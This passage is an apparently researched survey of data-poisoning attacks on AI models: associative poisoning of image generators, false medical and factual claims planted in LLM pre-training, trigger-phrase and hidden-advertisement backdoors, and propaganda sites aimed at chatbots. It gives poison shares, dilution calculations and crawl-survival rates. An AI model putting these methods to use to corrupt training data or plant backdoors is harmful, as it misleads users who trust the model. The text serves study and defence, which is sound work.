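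Associative poisoning also leaves each picture looking acceptable. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025) describe the attack in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*. It changes how often two features appear together in the training data without changing how common each feature is. Suppose an attacker wants a generator to associate suits with men. The table shows an invented dataset of 1,000 office portraits before and after the attack.

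| Portraits | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Women in suits | 250 | 50 |
| Women in other clothes | 250 | 450 |
| Men in suits | 250 | 450 |
| Men in other clothes | 250 | 50 |
| All women | 500 | 500 |
| All people in suits | 500 | 500 |

The attacker replaces 200 pictures of women in suits with women in other clothes, and 200 pictures of men in other clothes with men in suits. This reduces women's share of the people in suits from half to a tenth, but the total numbers of women and suits stay the same, so counting either would not reveal the change. Checking the pictures one at a time would not reveal it either, because every replacement can be a genuine photograph with a correct caption.

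Mohus and colleagues define the attack with four proportions. *P*<sub>11</sub> is the share of pictures with both features, *P*<sub>00</sub> the share with neither, and *P*<sub>10</sub> and *P*<sub>01</sub> the shares with only the first or only the second. The attacker chooses an amount *ε* and changes them as follows:

$$P_{11} + \varepsilon, \quad P_{00} + \varepsilon, \quad P_{10} - \varepsilon, \quad P_{01} - \varepsilon$$

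The first feature's total frequency is *P*<sub>11</sub> + *P*<sub>10</sub>, so the two changes cancel out. The same happens for the second feature. In the portrait example, with women as the first feature and suits as the second, *ε* is −0.2. The correlation between the features falls from 0 to −0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1.

A generator imitates its training data, so it should reproduce the new correlation. The researchers tested this with Diffusion StyleGAN and a second diffusion-based generator, training ten clean and ten poisoned copies for each comparison. With pictures of faces, they tried to link a slightly open mouth with lipstick. The correlation in the generated faces rose from 0.13 to 0.48 for Diffusion StyleGAN and from 0.02 to 0.20 for the other model. With pictures of food, the correlation rose by between 0.03 (olive oil and eggs) and 0.28 (vanilla extract and baking soda).

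The attack requires far more control over the data than Nightshade does. In one worked example with the face dataset, the attacker replaces 70,170 pictures, or 58% of the total. Smaller amounts also had an effect, but the difference from the clean models became statistically significant only when the attacker controlled more than about 10% of the data. The generators were small and made 64-by-64-pixel pictures without a written prompt. The experiments don't show whether the attack would change what a commercial system draws when someone asks for a lawyer.

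Mohus and colleagues report that poisoning did not significantly change how often each targeted feature appeared in these experiments. But the models differed so much from one another that a sizeable shift could have gone undetected, which weakens this evidence of stealth. In one comparison, the share of generated faces with high cheekbones ranged from 6% to 51% across the 20 models. Picture quality was also significantly worse in the poisoned Diffusion StyleGAN models trained on faces. The researchers respond that a real victim would have no clean models for comparison.

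The researchers' proposed defence is to measure the association between every pair of labelled features and flag the most extreme pairs as suspicious. Forty features make only 780 pairs, which are easy for a computer to check. But the method needs labels, which many datasets lack, and the researchers acknowledge that it is hard to tell a planted link from one that occurs naturally. Beards and men go together in any dataset of faces, for example, and an attacker's correlation could well be weaker.

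## False claims in pre-training data

Most attacks on language models described so far used fine-tuning, but models acquire much of their factual knowledge earlier, in pre-training. An attacker who plants false claims in the pre-training data could change what a model presents as fact to anyone who asks about the subject, however they word the question. Researchers often call the target a belief, which here means only that the model gives one answer a higher probability than a competing one.

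### Medical misinformation in The Pile

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted false medical articles in The Pile, a public dataset that developers often use for training. TechSpot reports that they chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The dataset mentioned these 60 topics more than 14 million times.

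The misinformation was cheap to produce because a language model wrote it. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the team generated 150,000 articles within 24 hours. In one test, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. The 2,000 articles this required cost five dollars to generate, and the replacement led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content.

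Alber and colleagues used blinded clinical review to judge harm, according to *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026). In a blinded review, the reviewers do not know which model wrote each passage. If they knew, they might look harder for mistakes in passages from a poisoned model. The review article *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes the prompts as adversarial, so the result may not show how often a patient's ordinary question would get a harmful answer.

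The researchers, quoted in Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, say that their models also produced more harmful content than the baseline about medical concepts the attack had not targeted. This was in a larger attack than the vaccine test. False articles on many medical topics have little in common except that they contradict accepted medicine, and the models may have learned that general pattern.

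The poisoned models scored as well as before on standard language benchmarks. Tian and Rizoiu found a similar result when they trained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B on false statements about capital cities and another on true ones. On the MMLU exam, the copy trained on false statements scored only 0.31 percentage points lower than the other, which could be chance. Both scored more than four points below the original model, so most of the loss came from the extra training. A developer who compared the poisoned copy only with the original would have blamed the false statements for that loss.

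The effect of the false articles, like that of Nightshade's altered pictures, depends mainly on their share of the material on the same subject, not of the whole dataset. If 0.1% of the 100 billion tokens were about vaccines, the million false tokens would make up about 1% of the text on vaccines.

### One belief attack and three trigger phrases

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) compared an attack on beliefs with three attacks that need a trigger phrase. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. For each attack they poisoned 0.1% of the data, or 100 million tokens, a hundred times as many as in the vaccine test.

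The models then went through alignment training, which teaches a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. The training was fine-tuning on good answers, followed by preference training. The attacker had no control over this stage.

| Attacker's goal | Needs a trigger phrase | Result after alignment training |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of answers were gibberish |
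| Repeat a confidential prompt | Yes | Models above one billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a handcrafted attack |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Favour a chosen answer | No | A consistent shift towards the planted answer |

For the belief attack, Zhang and colleagues used 50 product comparisons, such as HP against Epson printers, and 50 factual ones, such as whether the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. They picked the favoured product at random but always chose the wrong answer for the factual comparisons. For each comparison, they used 40 differently worded questions for the poison and kept another ten for testing.

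To score a test question *x*, they compared the probabilities of two prepared answers. The attack succeeded if

$$p(y_{\text{target}} \mid x) > p(y_{\text{alternative}} \mid x)$$

One answer might state that HP makes more reliable printers than Epson, and the other would use the same words with the names swapped, so neither benefits from its length or style. An unpoisoned model would still favour a randomly chosen product about half the time, so the researchers reported the increase over a clean control.

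The test shows which of two answers is more probable, which can differ from what the model would write. In three model families, Tian and Rizoiu found answers that stated the planted falsehood even though the true answer had scored higher in a paired comparison, and they found no cases of the opposite. Paired scoring may therefore miss some successful attacks. In one of the few full answers that Zhang and colleagues published, the 7-billion-parameter model, after alignment training, wrote that Texas was slightly smaller than California and gave an area for each state. Texas is much larger, and both figures were wrong.

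The researchers tried smaller amounts of poison only with the gibberish attack, which still worked at 0.001%, so that figure doesn't show how little poison would shift a belief. The planted text was also very repetitive. It consisted of 4,000 short dialogues, 40 for each of 100 comparisons, so the models must have trained on each one many times to reach 100 million tokens. False claims that people spread online would probably be more varied.

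### Why 250 documents may not change a belief

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to train models of every size they tested to produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. Doubling or halving the clean data for the smaller models made little difference. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than whether the dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones. But all these attacks used a trigger phrase, and the researchers did not settle whether more complex behaviour would need more poisoned data, or whether behaviour planted in pre-training would survive realistic alignment training.

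A meaningless trigger phrase doesn't appear in clean documents, so adding more of them doesn't teach the model that normal text should follow the phrase. By contrast, accurate documents about vaccines contradict false ones, and a larger training set usually contains more accurate documents.

A simplified calculation shows the difference. Suppose an attacker plants *n* documents among *D* honest ones, and a fraction *f* of the honest documents concern the same subject. The poisoned share of the text on that subject is then

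$$s = \frac{n}{n + fD}$$

For a meaningless phrase, *f* is zero, so *s* is 100% however large the dataset grows. Suppose instead that the subject is a common drug, and one honest document in 10,000 discusses it. A dataset of 10 million honest documents then has 1,000 about the drug, and 250 planted documents make up 20% of the text about it. A dataset 20 times as large has 20,000 honest documents about the drug, and the same 250 planted ones make up only 1.2%. The attacker would need 5,000 planted documents to get back to 20%.

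A real model could behave differently. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which might offset some of the dilution, and many honest documents about a drug never address the particular false claim. A false claim that nobody has contradicted, such as one about an obscure company, may be almost as easy to plant as a response to a trigger phrase.

### Experiments on number and share

Some evidence supports the idea that true and false claims compete. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) studied continual pre-training, in which developers update a finished model with newly collected text. They wrote true and false versions of 52 facts, such as that the capital of France is Paris (true) or Marseille (false), in styles ranging from news to social media. They then trained four models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on these claims alone.

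| False share of the claims | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% to 9% |
| 50% | 27% to 33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, with a peak of about 64% |

Even with equal numbers of true and false claims, the models gave the false answer less than a third of the time, perhaps because of their original training. However, raising the share of false claims also raised their number, so the experiment does not separate the two effects. The models' answers also shifted more on common, concrete facts than on specialised ones. This fits poorly with the idea that true and false claims compete, because the original training data presumably contained far more text supporting the common facts.

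*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts, with between 1 and 500 documents for each. The belief rate was 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100, and 0.32 with 500. More repetition helps, but apparently only up to a point, since going from 100 to 500 documents added just four percentage points.

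Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, came closer to testing whether the amount of poison matters or its share of the training data. They repeated the paired-answer test with three of Zhang and colleagues' product comparisons, on models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The poison made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the training tokens. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at any given share the largest model was trained on 20 times as much poison as the smallest (at 0.1%, about 52 million tokens compared with 2.6 million).

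Before fine-tuning, the shift was roughly the same across model sizes, particularly at the higher shares of poison. If only the amount of poison mattered, the largest model should have shifted the most. This suggests that share matters for a preference, though the smallest model might already have had more poison than it needed. After fine-tuning on clean data, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. A planted belief's persistence in a small model is therefore weak evidence that it would persist in a large one. However, Zhang and colleagues found a lasting shift in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so alignment training does not always remove a planted belief.

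The number of poisoned examples may not by itself determine whether a model learns even a simple triggered behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, researchers trained models to answer in German when a prompt came from "Michael". With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B learned this from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. When the researchers added more clean data to the 500, the model answered in German less often once training batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. The share of poisoned examples also mattered more than their number in a 2026 experiment on preference data, which a later section covers.

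The most direct test would keep the number of false documents fixed and add accurate ones about the same subject. Yan and colleagues did this in fine-tuning, where unpoisoned examples about Joe Biden sharply reduced the planted slant. None of the pre-training experiments above included this test for a factual claim, so it remains uncertain how many false documents are needed to change what a large model outputs about a well-known fact.

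### From comment sections to training data

For an attacker who can only post on other people's websites, it matters a lot whether success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment would end up in a training set, using stored copies of web pages and posting nothing online.

Comment systems appeared on 3.4% of the sampled pages. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives about a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds. If 250 documents were enough to poison a model, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting.

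It is much harder for an attacker to control a fixed share of the tokens. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words. If a typical page has 1,000 words, successful comments on 0.13% of all pages would make up only about 0.005% of the text, a twentieth of the share Zhang and colleagues used. Even that assumes the attacker tried every page on the web. Zhang and colleagues argue that 0.1% is practical through Wikipedia, since someone who altered 6.5% of it could control up to 0.27% of a training set like theirs. An attacker could also publish entire websites, as real propaganda operations do.

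Some developers have a model rewrite web text before they train on it, and false claims survive this step better than gibberish does. In a test by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the poison meant to produce gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a belief. The claims survive because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning of a text, which is all this attack depends on.

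### Checking answers against the truth

A false belief about the size of Texas is easier to identify than a slant, because anyone can look up the answer. A developer can ask the model thousands of factual questions and check its answers against a reference work, without knowing what an attacker might have planted. Wrong answers would not prove an attack, since clean models also make mistakes, but they would still need correcting. Developers have no such reference for Zhang and colleagues' product comparisons when the question is which brand is better overall.

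Alber and colleagues built a check of this kind with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as the link between a drug and the disease it treats. Their algorithm compared the model's medical statements with these relationships and caught 91.9% of harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of warnings that were correct, was 85.7%, which implies that about one warning in five was a false alarm. The check is also limited to relationships in the graph, which needs updating as medicine changes.

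Choosing what to check is harder when a false story has several parts. Tian and Rizoiu studied Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires, which falsely claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the false posts, on corrected versions or on unrelated text, then asked the copies for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

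The models trained on the false posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three after the corrected posts and one after the unrelated text. Most of the prompts did not mention arson. Seven of the 15 gave the number 183, while others gave figures such as 13 or 133. A search for "183" would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording of the posts separately to see which one led to the false story in the answers. When the training text gave the correct number, 24, but called the cases arrests for arson, 58.3% of the answers still repeated the claim about arrests. When it gave the false number, 183, but described the charges correctly, none did.

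Later training on true claims does not always undo the damage done by false ones. Tian and Rizoiu devised a game in which a program picks a country's capital from eight cards, using only a model's answers to yes-or-no questions. In one experiment, they trained models on false capitals in place of the true ones, then on the true ones. When asked directly, these corrected models favoured the right capital at least 96.4% of the time. But the program picked the right card in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than chance. With models given the same correction without the earlier false training, it picked the right card in 88.4% of games. The damage was much smaller when the first stage had included the true statements alongside the false ones. A model can pass a direct factual test and still give poor answers when a task uses the fact indirectly.

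Fact-checking also catches little when an attacker plants only accurate statements. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) tests this in retrieval poisoning, not in training. The researchers prepared seven documents for each side of 42 controversial topics and reviewed those flagged for factual problems or weak evidence. They then planted documents from one side at a time.

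## What an attacker gains from persuasive output

A one-sided account made up of accurate statements gives a fact-checker nothing to correct, so it looks more useful to an attacker than output containing a wrong name. Researchers have also suggested that slanted output can reach ordinary users without a special trigger, that the model can supply reasons suited to each question, and that no single answer proves tampering. Not all of these advantages come from persuasion, and they leave the attacker with less control and more uncertainty.

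### Claimed advantages over a wrong label

Attacks can reach ordinary users without persuasive output. Shadowcast's label attack also works on any photograph of Donald Trump that someone uploads. But someone who sees Trump called Joe Biden will probably notice the mistake and trust the model less, while someone who reads a criticism of a politician may notice nothing odd.

A slanted summary can be accurate, as the spun news summaries showed, but accuracy may do little to convince the reader. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how far text conversations with AI systems and with people changed participants' views. Participants were poor at spotting false claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate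 claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Attackers who only want to convince readers therefore lose little by lying, and accuracy mainly helps them get past developers, journalists and filters.

A model that has learned a narrative can also respond to objections, which a fixed phrase can't do. If a parent objects that video games keep children indoors, the model can argue that games improve reflexes. Human raters found the answers from Shadowcast's poisoned models coherent, but nobody measured whether the answers persuaded them.

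It is hard to prove tampering from a single answer. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, 6% of the clean model's answers about OpenAI were negative, compared with 72% of the poisoned model's. Suppose one chatbot in 1,000 is poisoned this way, and someone asks each of the 1,000 one question about OpenAI. About 60 clean chatbots will give a negative answer, and the poisoned one probably will too. A negative answer therefore has only about a 1% chance of having come from the poisoned chatbot.

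This protects the attacker from a single suspicious user but not from an auditor. An auditor who asked 200 questions would get about 144 negative answers from the poisoned model and about 12 from the clean one. One wrong label is not proof either, because clean models also misidentify people. A fixed slogan is the easiest kind of output to trace, since a clean model would hardly ever write the same promotional sentence by chance.

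### Experiments on whether AI changes minds

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. In the first experiment, the persuasive conversations had a median length of 14 minutes.

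The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved people's ratings by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. The table shows how the human persuaders compared.

| Human persuaders | Shift relative to control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
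| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The last row uses the AI's result from the second experiment alone, so its two figures add up to slightly more than those in the other rows. The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

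The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. Debaters in the first experiment wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

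This only partly supports the idea that slanted output is more persuasive when its reasons are fitted to the reader. Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell whether each claim added a little persuasive effect, whether more claims raised the chance of including one the person found convincing, or whether a long list made the case look strong. Only the second explanation depends on matching reasons to the reader.

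The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 from the first three experiments rated their views five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

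An assistant that slants its answers while people look something up may have less influence. In randomised trials on UK political issues, people who researched facts with a chatbot learned as much as those who used a search engine. In follow-up trials, prompting the chatbots to flatter or persuade made no detectable difference to the beliefs people formed. These trials concerned factual questions, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured agreement with policies, which may be easier to change by argument.

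### From a prompted persuader to a poisoned model

None of these experiments used a poisoned model. Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI systems to persuade, using a strategy that earlier research had found to work best. A poisoned model may learn to be negative about a subject but not to present a lot of evidence. It may also give one short answer instead of six long replies. Poisoning can also make answers worse, as it did for those about Biden in Yan and colleagues' study. A single answer from a poisoned chatbot would therefore probably move opinion less than these conversations did, but the size of its effect is unknown.

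An attacker might benefit from repetition, since people could return to a poisoned model with new questions for months. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a persuasive AI can only persuade people it reaches, and that for mass persuasion the number of people exposed can matter more than the strength of each message. Anyone can already instruct a model to write propaganda, but poisoning somebody else's popular chatbot gives an attacker access to people who have chosen to ask it for help and who may think it is impartial.

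### What the attacker gives up

The effect on public opinion could still be small. If one voter in 20 had a conversation as persuasive as those in the experiments, and 1.9 points of the shift lasted, the average rating across all voters would move by less than a tenth of a point on the 100-point scale. Even a small shift might be worth having in a close contest, but an attacker can't count on people asking about the right subject.

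An attacker who plants a narrative also loses control of the wording. One model poisoned by Shadowcast praised broccoli in a photograph of a hamburger, which could make a reader doubt the whole answer. A propagandist may not mind which hostile argument the model makes, but an advertiser usually needs it to print the correct name and web address.

What the model has already learned about a subject can also weaken the slant. Honest examples about Biden, for instance, greatly weakened Yan and colleagues' attack on him. Answers about obscure subjects are easier to slant because the model has learned less about them, but fewer people will read those answers.

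Checking whether the attack worked is also difficult. Someone who plants web pages for training may have to wait months for the next model, and has no clean copy of a commercial model for comparison. Mistakes can go unnoticed. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research lab at the US think tank the Atlantic Council, examined a Chinese influence operation called Glassbridge. Many of the operation's sites loaded their articles with JavaScript. The crawler for Common Crawl, a public web archive widely used for AI training, does not run JavaScript, so the archive saved the pages without their text.

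An attacker who can see that a chatbot's answers have changed still doesn't know whether they changed readers' opinions. A shop can count visits and sales, but a government would have to find the effect in opinion polls, which news events and ordinary campaigning also influence.

### Advertising with a fixed slogan

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Ads*, studied an attack with an obvious commercial use. A vision-language model adds an advertisement when the picture or question concerns a chosen subject, such as food, and the user also asks for a recommendation. Someone who uploads a photograph of a meal and asks what to cook would get a useful answer followed by a sentence sending them to a food website, but they would get no advertisement if they only asked what was on the plate.

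A concept triggers a fixed slogan, and an answer counts as a success only if it ends with those exact words. Fixing the slogan lets the advertiser control the wording. The slogan appears when the user wants advice, and the correct answer above it may make it seem trustworthy, so the model doesn't have to argue for the product. The earlier paper *Shadow-activated backdoor attacks on multimodal large language models* also planted promotional slogans, in five models.

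Yao and colleagues tested three models on food, cars and animals, with 3,200 training examples and 800 test examples for each subject. The table shows the range across the three models after the attacker fine-tuned them. Recall is the share of suitable requests that produced the slogan, and precision is the share of slogans that appeared where the attacker wanted them.

| Subject | Share of training data poisoned | Recall | Precision |
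|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 23.6% | 96% to 97% | 97% to 98% |
| Animals | 27.7% | 92% to 94% | 94% to 99% |
| Cars | 12.0% | 73% to 86% | 78% to 88% |

The researchers report almost no false positives, but on the car task up to 22% of a model's advertisements were misplaced. Both can be roughly right. If about 12% of the test requests were suitable for an advertisement, as in the training data, the weakest model would have placed about 20 unwanted advertisements across some 700 unsuitable requests. That is around 3% of those requests but more than a fifth of the model's advertisements.

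Yao and colleagues attribute the weaker results for cars to the smaller share of poisoned examples. That may be true after fine-tuning, but cars also had the lowest recall in one test with Qwen3-VL-8B where the attacker wrote a hidden instruction instead of training the model. The difference must have at least one other cause, such as how easily a model recognises that a question is about cars.

Comparing poisoning with the hidden instruction also shows what an attacker gains from changing the model. The instruction achieved 90% recall for food on Qwen3-VL-8B but reduced its accuracy on ordinary questions from 64% to 50%, and it hardly worked on the two smaller models. After poisoned fine-tuning, all three models were within three percentage points of the accuracy of copies fine-tuned on clean data, so a user would have little reason to suspect a fault. The researchers report that further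 training on clean data did not remove the behaviour without making the model substantially worse.

In this version, the attacker supplies the finished model and can poison a large part of its training data. Someone who contributed a few examples to another developer's dataset would have less power. The experiment used invented slogans, so it shows that such advertising is possible, but not that a company has tried it.

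Companies do pay to influence chatbots in other ways, such as generative engine optimisation (GEO), which aims to make online material more likely to appear in AI answers. In *AI Manipulation*, Miller counts more than 50 companies in the field. A business that can get a chatbot to recommend it by publishing web pages has less reason to take the legal and technical risks of poisoning a model.

### The Pravda network and scarce coverage

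Political campaigns have adopted similar methods. The Pravda network, a collection of websites, publishes pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project estimates in *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* that the network publishes more than three million articles a year. The Decoder reported that one of the network's sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

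The American Sunlight Project found the sites so awkward for people to use that it suspected their main audience was automated. It called the practice "LLM grooming", meaning the mass publication of false stories to influence language models. It inferred this motive from the sites' design and volume. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' article on the same research, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, refers only to a "potential intent". Leaked documents reported in The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* are more direct, describing a Russian plan to shape what AI systems would later "know" about the war in Ukraine.

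Much of the alarm came from a 2025 test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. It questioned ten chatbots about 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55% of responses, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no answer in the rest, according to Gizmodo's *Russia is grooming global AI models to cite propaganda sources*.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure. The researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots, using four instances of each in both Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 answers, only 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used it to support the claim. The researchers say NewsGuard relied on obscure questions and failed to separate falsehoods the chatbots repeated from those they flagged as disinformation.

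Chatbots cited Pravda sites almost only when asked narrow questions about details that mainstream news had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable information is scarce. A chatbot that searches for a detail found only on Pravda sites may have no better source to use. The researchers argue that if grooming had succeeded, chatbots would also have cited these sites when answering broad questions.

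That argument seems too strong. A deliberate campaign could still succeed only on subjects with little competing coverage, and one way to exploit a gap is to publish a story that nobody else has. The researchers acknowledge that people can create data voids artificially. Their results are better evidence of the problem's size than of anyone's intentions. They show that people asking broad questions were unlikely to see the network cited, although 13 questions is a small sample.

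All four chatbots could search the web, and the Pravda links in their answers suggest that they found the material that way. DFRLab also looked for the network in training data. By November 2025, Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 of the network's English pages, up from 37 a year earlier. That is still a tiny share of the archive, which gains roughly two billion pages in each monthly release.

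DFRLab could not test whether models had learned from these pages, because it used Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model whose training data ended in December 2023, before the network had published most of its material. DFRLab still writes that the pages will "almost certainly" skew future answers on subjects important to Russian foreign policy. It cites Souly and colleagues' result on 250 documents as support, but that experiment planted gibberish rather than opinions.

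Tests with older propaganda gave mixed results. When given the opening of a January 2023 article about biological laboratories in Ukraine by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Developers filter their data, so they may not train on every archived page. Even a model that can complete the RT article might contradict its claims when a user asks about them.

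### The Hanover Institute

A website calling itself the Hanover Institute for Public Policy shows how a campaign can build a slant from real sources. According to Ynetnews' *124 reports in nine days*, which summarises a Guardian investigation, the site published 124 reports totalling more than 560,000 words between 6 and 14 August 2026. The institute apparently does not legally exist, and it names no researchers. Nearly every report's title is a question someone might ask a chatbot, such as whether Israel is committing genocide in Gaza.

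The reports cite institutions such as the World Bank, UN agencies and Amnesty International. According to the Guardian's analysis, the reports consistently present the evidence in ways that soften criticism of Israel. For example, when human rights groups accuse Israel of genocide or apartheid, 20 of the reports add that no court has issued a final verdict. A fact-checker who looked only at that statement would miss its cumulative effect. The slant also depends on irrelevant evidence, such as a study of antisemitic Facebook comments that 88 reports cite a total of 454 times, even when discussing land registration.

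The site only partly hid its sponsor. Gokmen (2026), in *Israel creates fake think tank in apparent bid to influence AI chatbots*, relays a report by the magazine Responsible Statecraft that a disclaimer on the site says Piro, a US company, created it on behalf of the Israeli government's advertising agency. Piro offers "AI Story Optimization" and says it designs its content for the way language models judge credibility.

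Piro received $900,000 from the Israeli government, according to the same report. 24 Kanal's *Ізраїль створив аналітичний центр для маніпуляції результатами видачі штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian article based on reporting by 404 Media, says that the money paid for audience research and distribution planning as well as content, and that another $100,000 followed in June. It also says that a detection tool classified the reports as AI-generated. If they were, writing them was probably a small part of the cost, since Alber and colleagues' AI-written articles cost only a few dollars.

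The site could influence chatbots through retrieval as soon as search tools found it. Influencing them through training would take longer, because a developer would first have to collect the reports and train a new model on them. Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, believes training may be the more important aim. He says in Cakirtekin (2026), *Pro-Israel website publishes hundreds of reports to shape responses of AI chatbots*, that a chatbot repeating a narrative from its training won't cite a source, so users can't check it.

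That would be an advantage for the attacker, but an answer without a citation does not prove that the chatbot learned the claim in training. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The attribution crisis in LLM search results*, examined about 14,000 conversations and found that chatbots with web access often fail to credit pages they have read. Cleveland-Stout also thinks the campaign is influencing chatbots, but the published accounts give no measurements of answers before and after the site appeared. He thinks Israel wants to move the polls, but adds that such efforts are "not changing" them.

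### The Demos tests of five models

The British think tank Demos did measure chatbots' answers. Miller, Perry and Devine, in *GEO for Geopolitics* (2026), studied material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights organisation. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021, and the US and the EU have imposed sanctions on it.

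*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes the test. Researchers took 50 stories from ten of the foundation's articles and asked models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral about them in English, French and German. Of the 3,000 answers, 16.6% endorsed the propaganda's claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims.

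Answers in the second group could mislead people without endorsing anything false, but they are not a measure of persuasion. An answer could omit the sanctions because it accepted the foundation's account or because it gave little detail about its sources. Combining the two groups would suggest that the propaganda succeeded almost half the time, which the test did not show.

The stories were also extreme. One claimed that Ukraine was using dead soldiers' bodies in meat products. Reputable outlets seldom discuss such claims, so a chatbot searching for information may find little except the original propaganda. The 16.6% rate applies to questions about these particular stories, not to ordinary questions about the war. OpenAI told Euronews that its model in the test had since been retired and had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT.

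Miller describes the method as retrieval poisoning. But flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a blog post criticising the report, objects that the researchers never ruled out that models remembered the stories from training. Asking the same questions with web search switched off would help distinguish the two explanations. A false answer that appeared only with search on would point to retrieval, while one that persisted with search off would have to come from the model itself.

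In the blog post, the critic also disputes the evidence of intent. The Demos report treats a tag that lets search engines show long extracts as a strong sign that the foundation was targeting AI. According to the critic, a standard WordPress plugin adds the tag automatically, and Euronews' own article about the report has the same tag. The tag is therefore poor evidence of deliberate targeting, but the counts of false or misleading answers don't depend on it.

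### The estimate of 500,000 responses a month

Tests with prepared questions can't show how often people encounter propaganda in everyday use. The American Sunlight Project tried to estimate this for the EU and arrived at 504,060 Russian-influenced responses about Ukraine each month. Its calculation can be written as

$$R = 0.18 \times q \sum_{c} P_c \, u_c \, k_c$$

For each country *c*, *P<sub>c</sub>* is the population, *u<sub>c</sub>* the share of people who use chatbots for news, and *k<sub>c</sub>* the share of news searches about Ukraine. Multiplying these three gives the number of visits about Ukraine, and *q* is the average number of questions per visit. The factor 0.18 is the share of answers assumed to show Russian influence.

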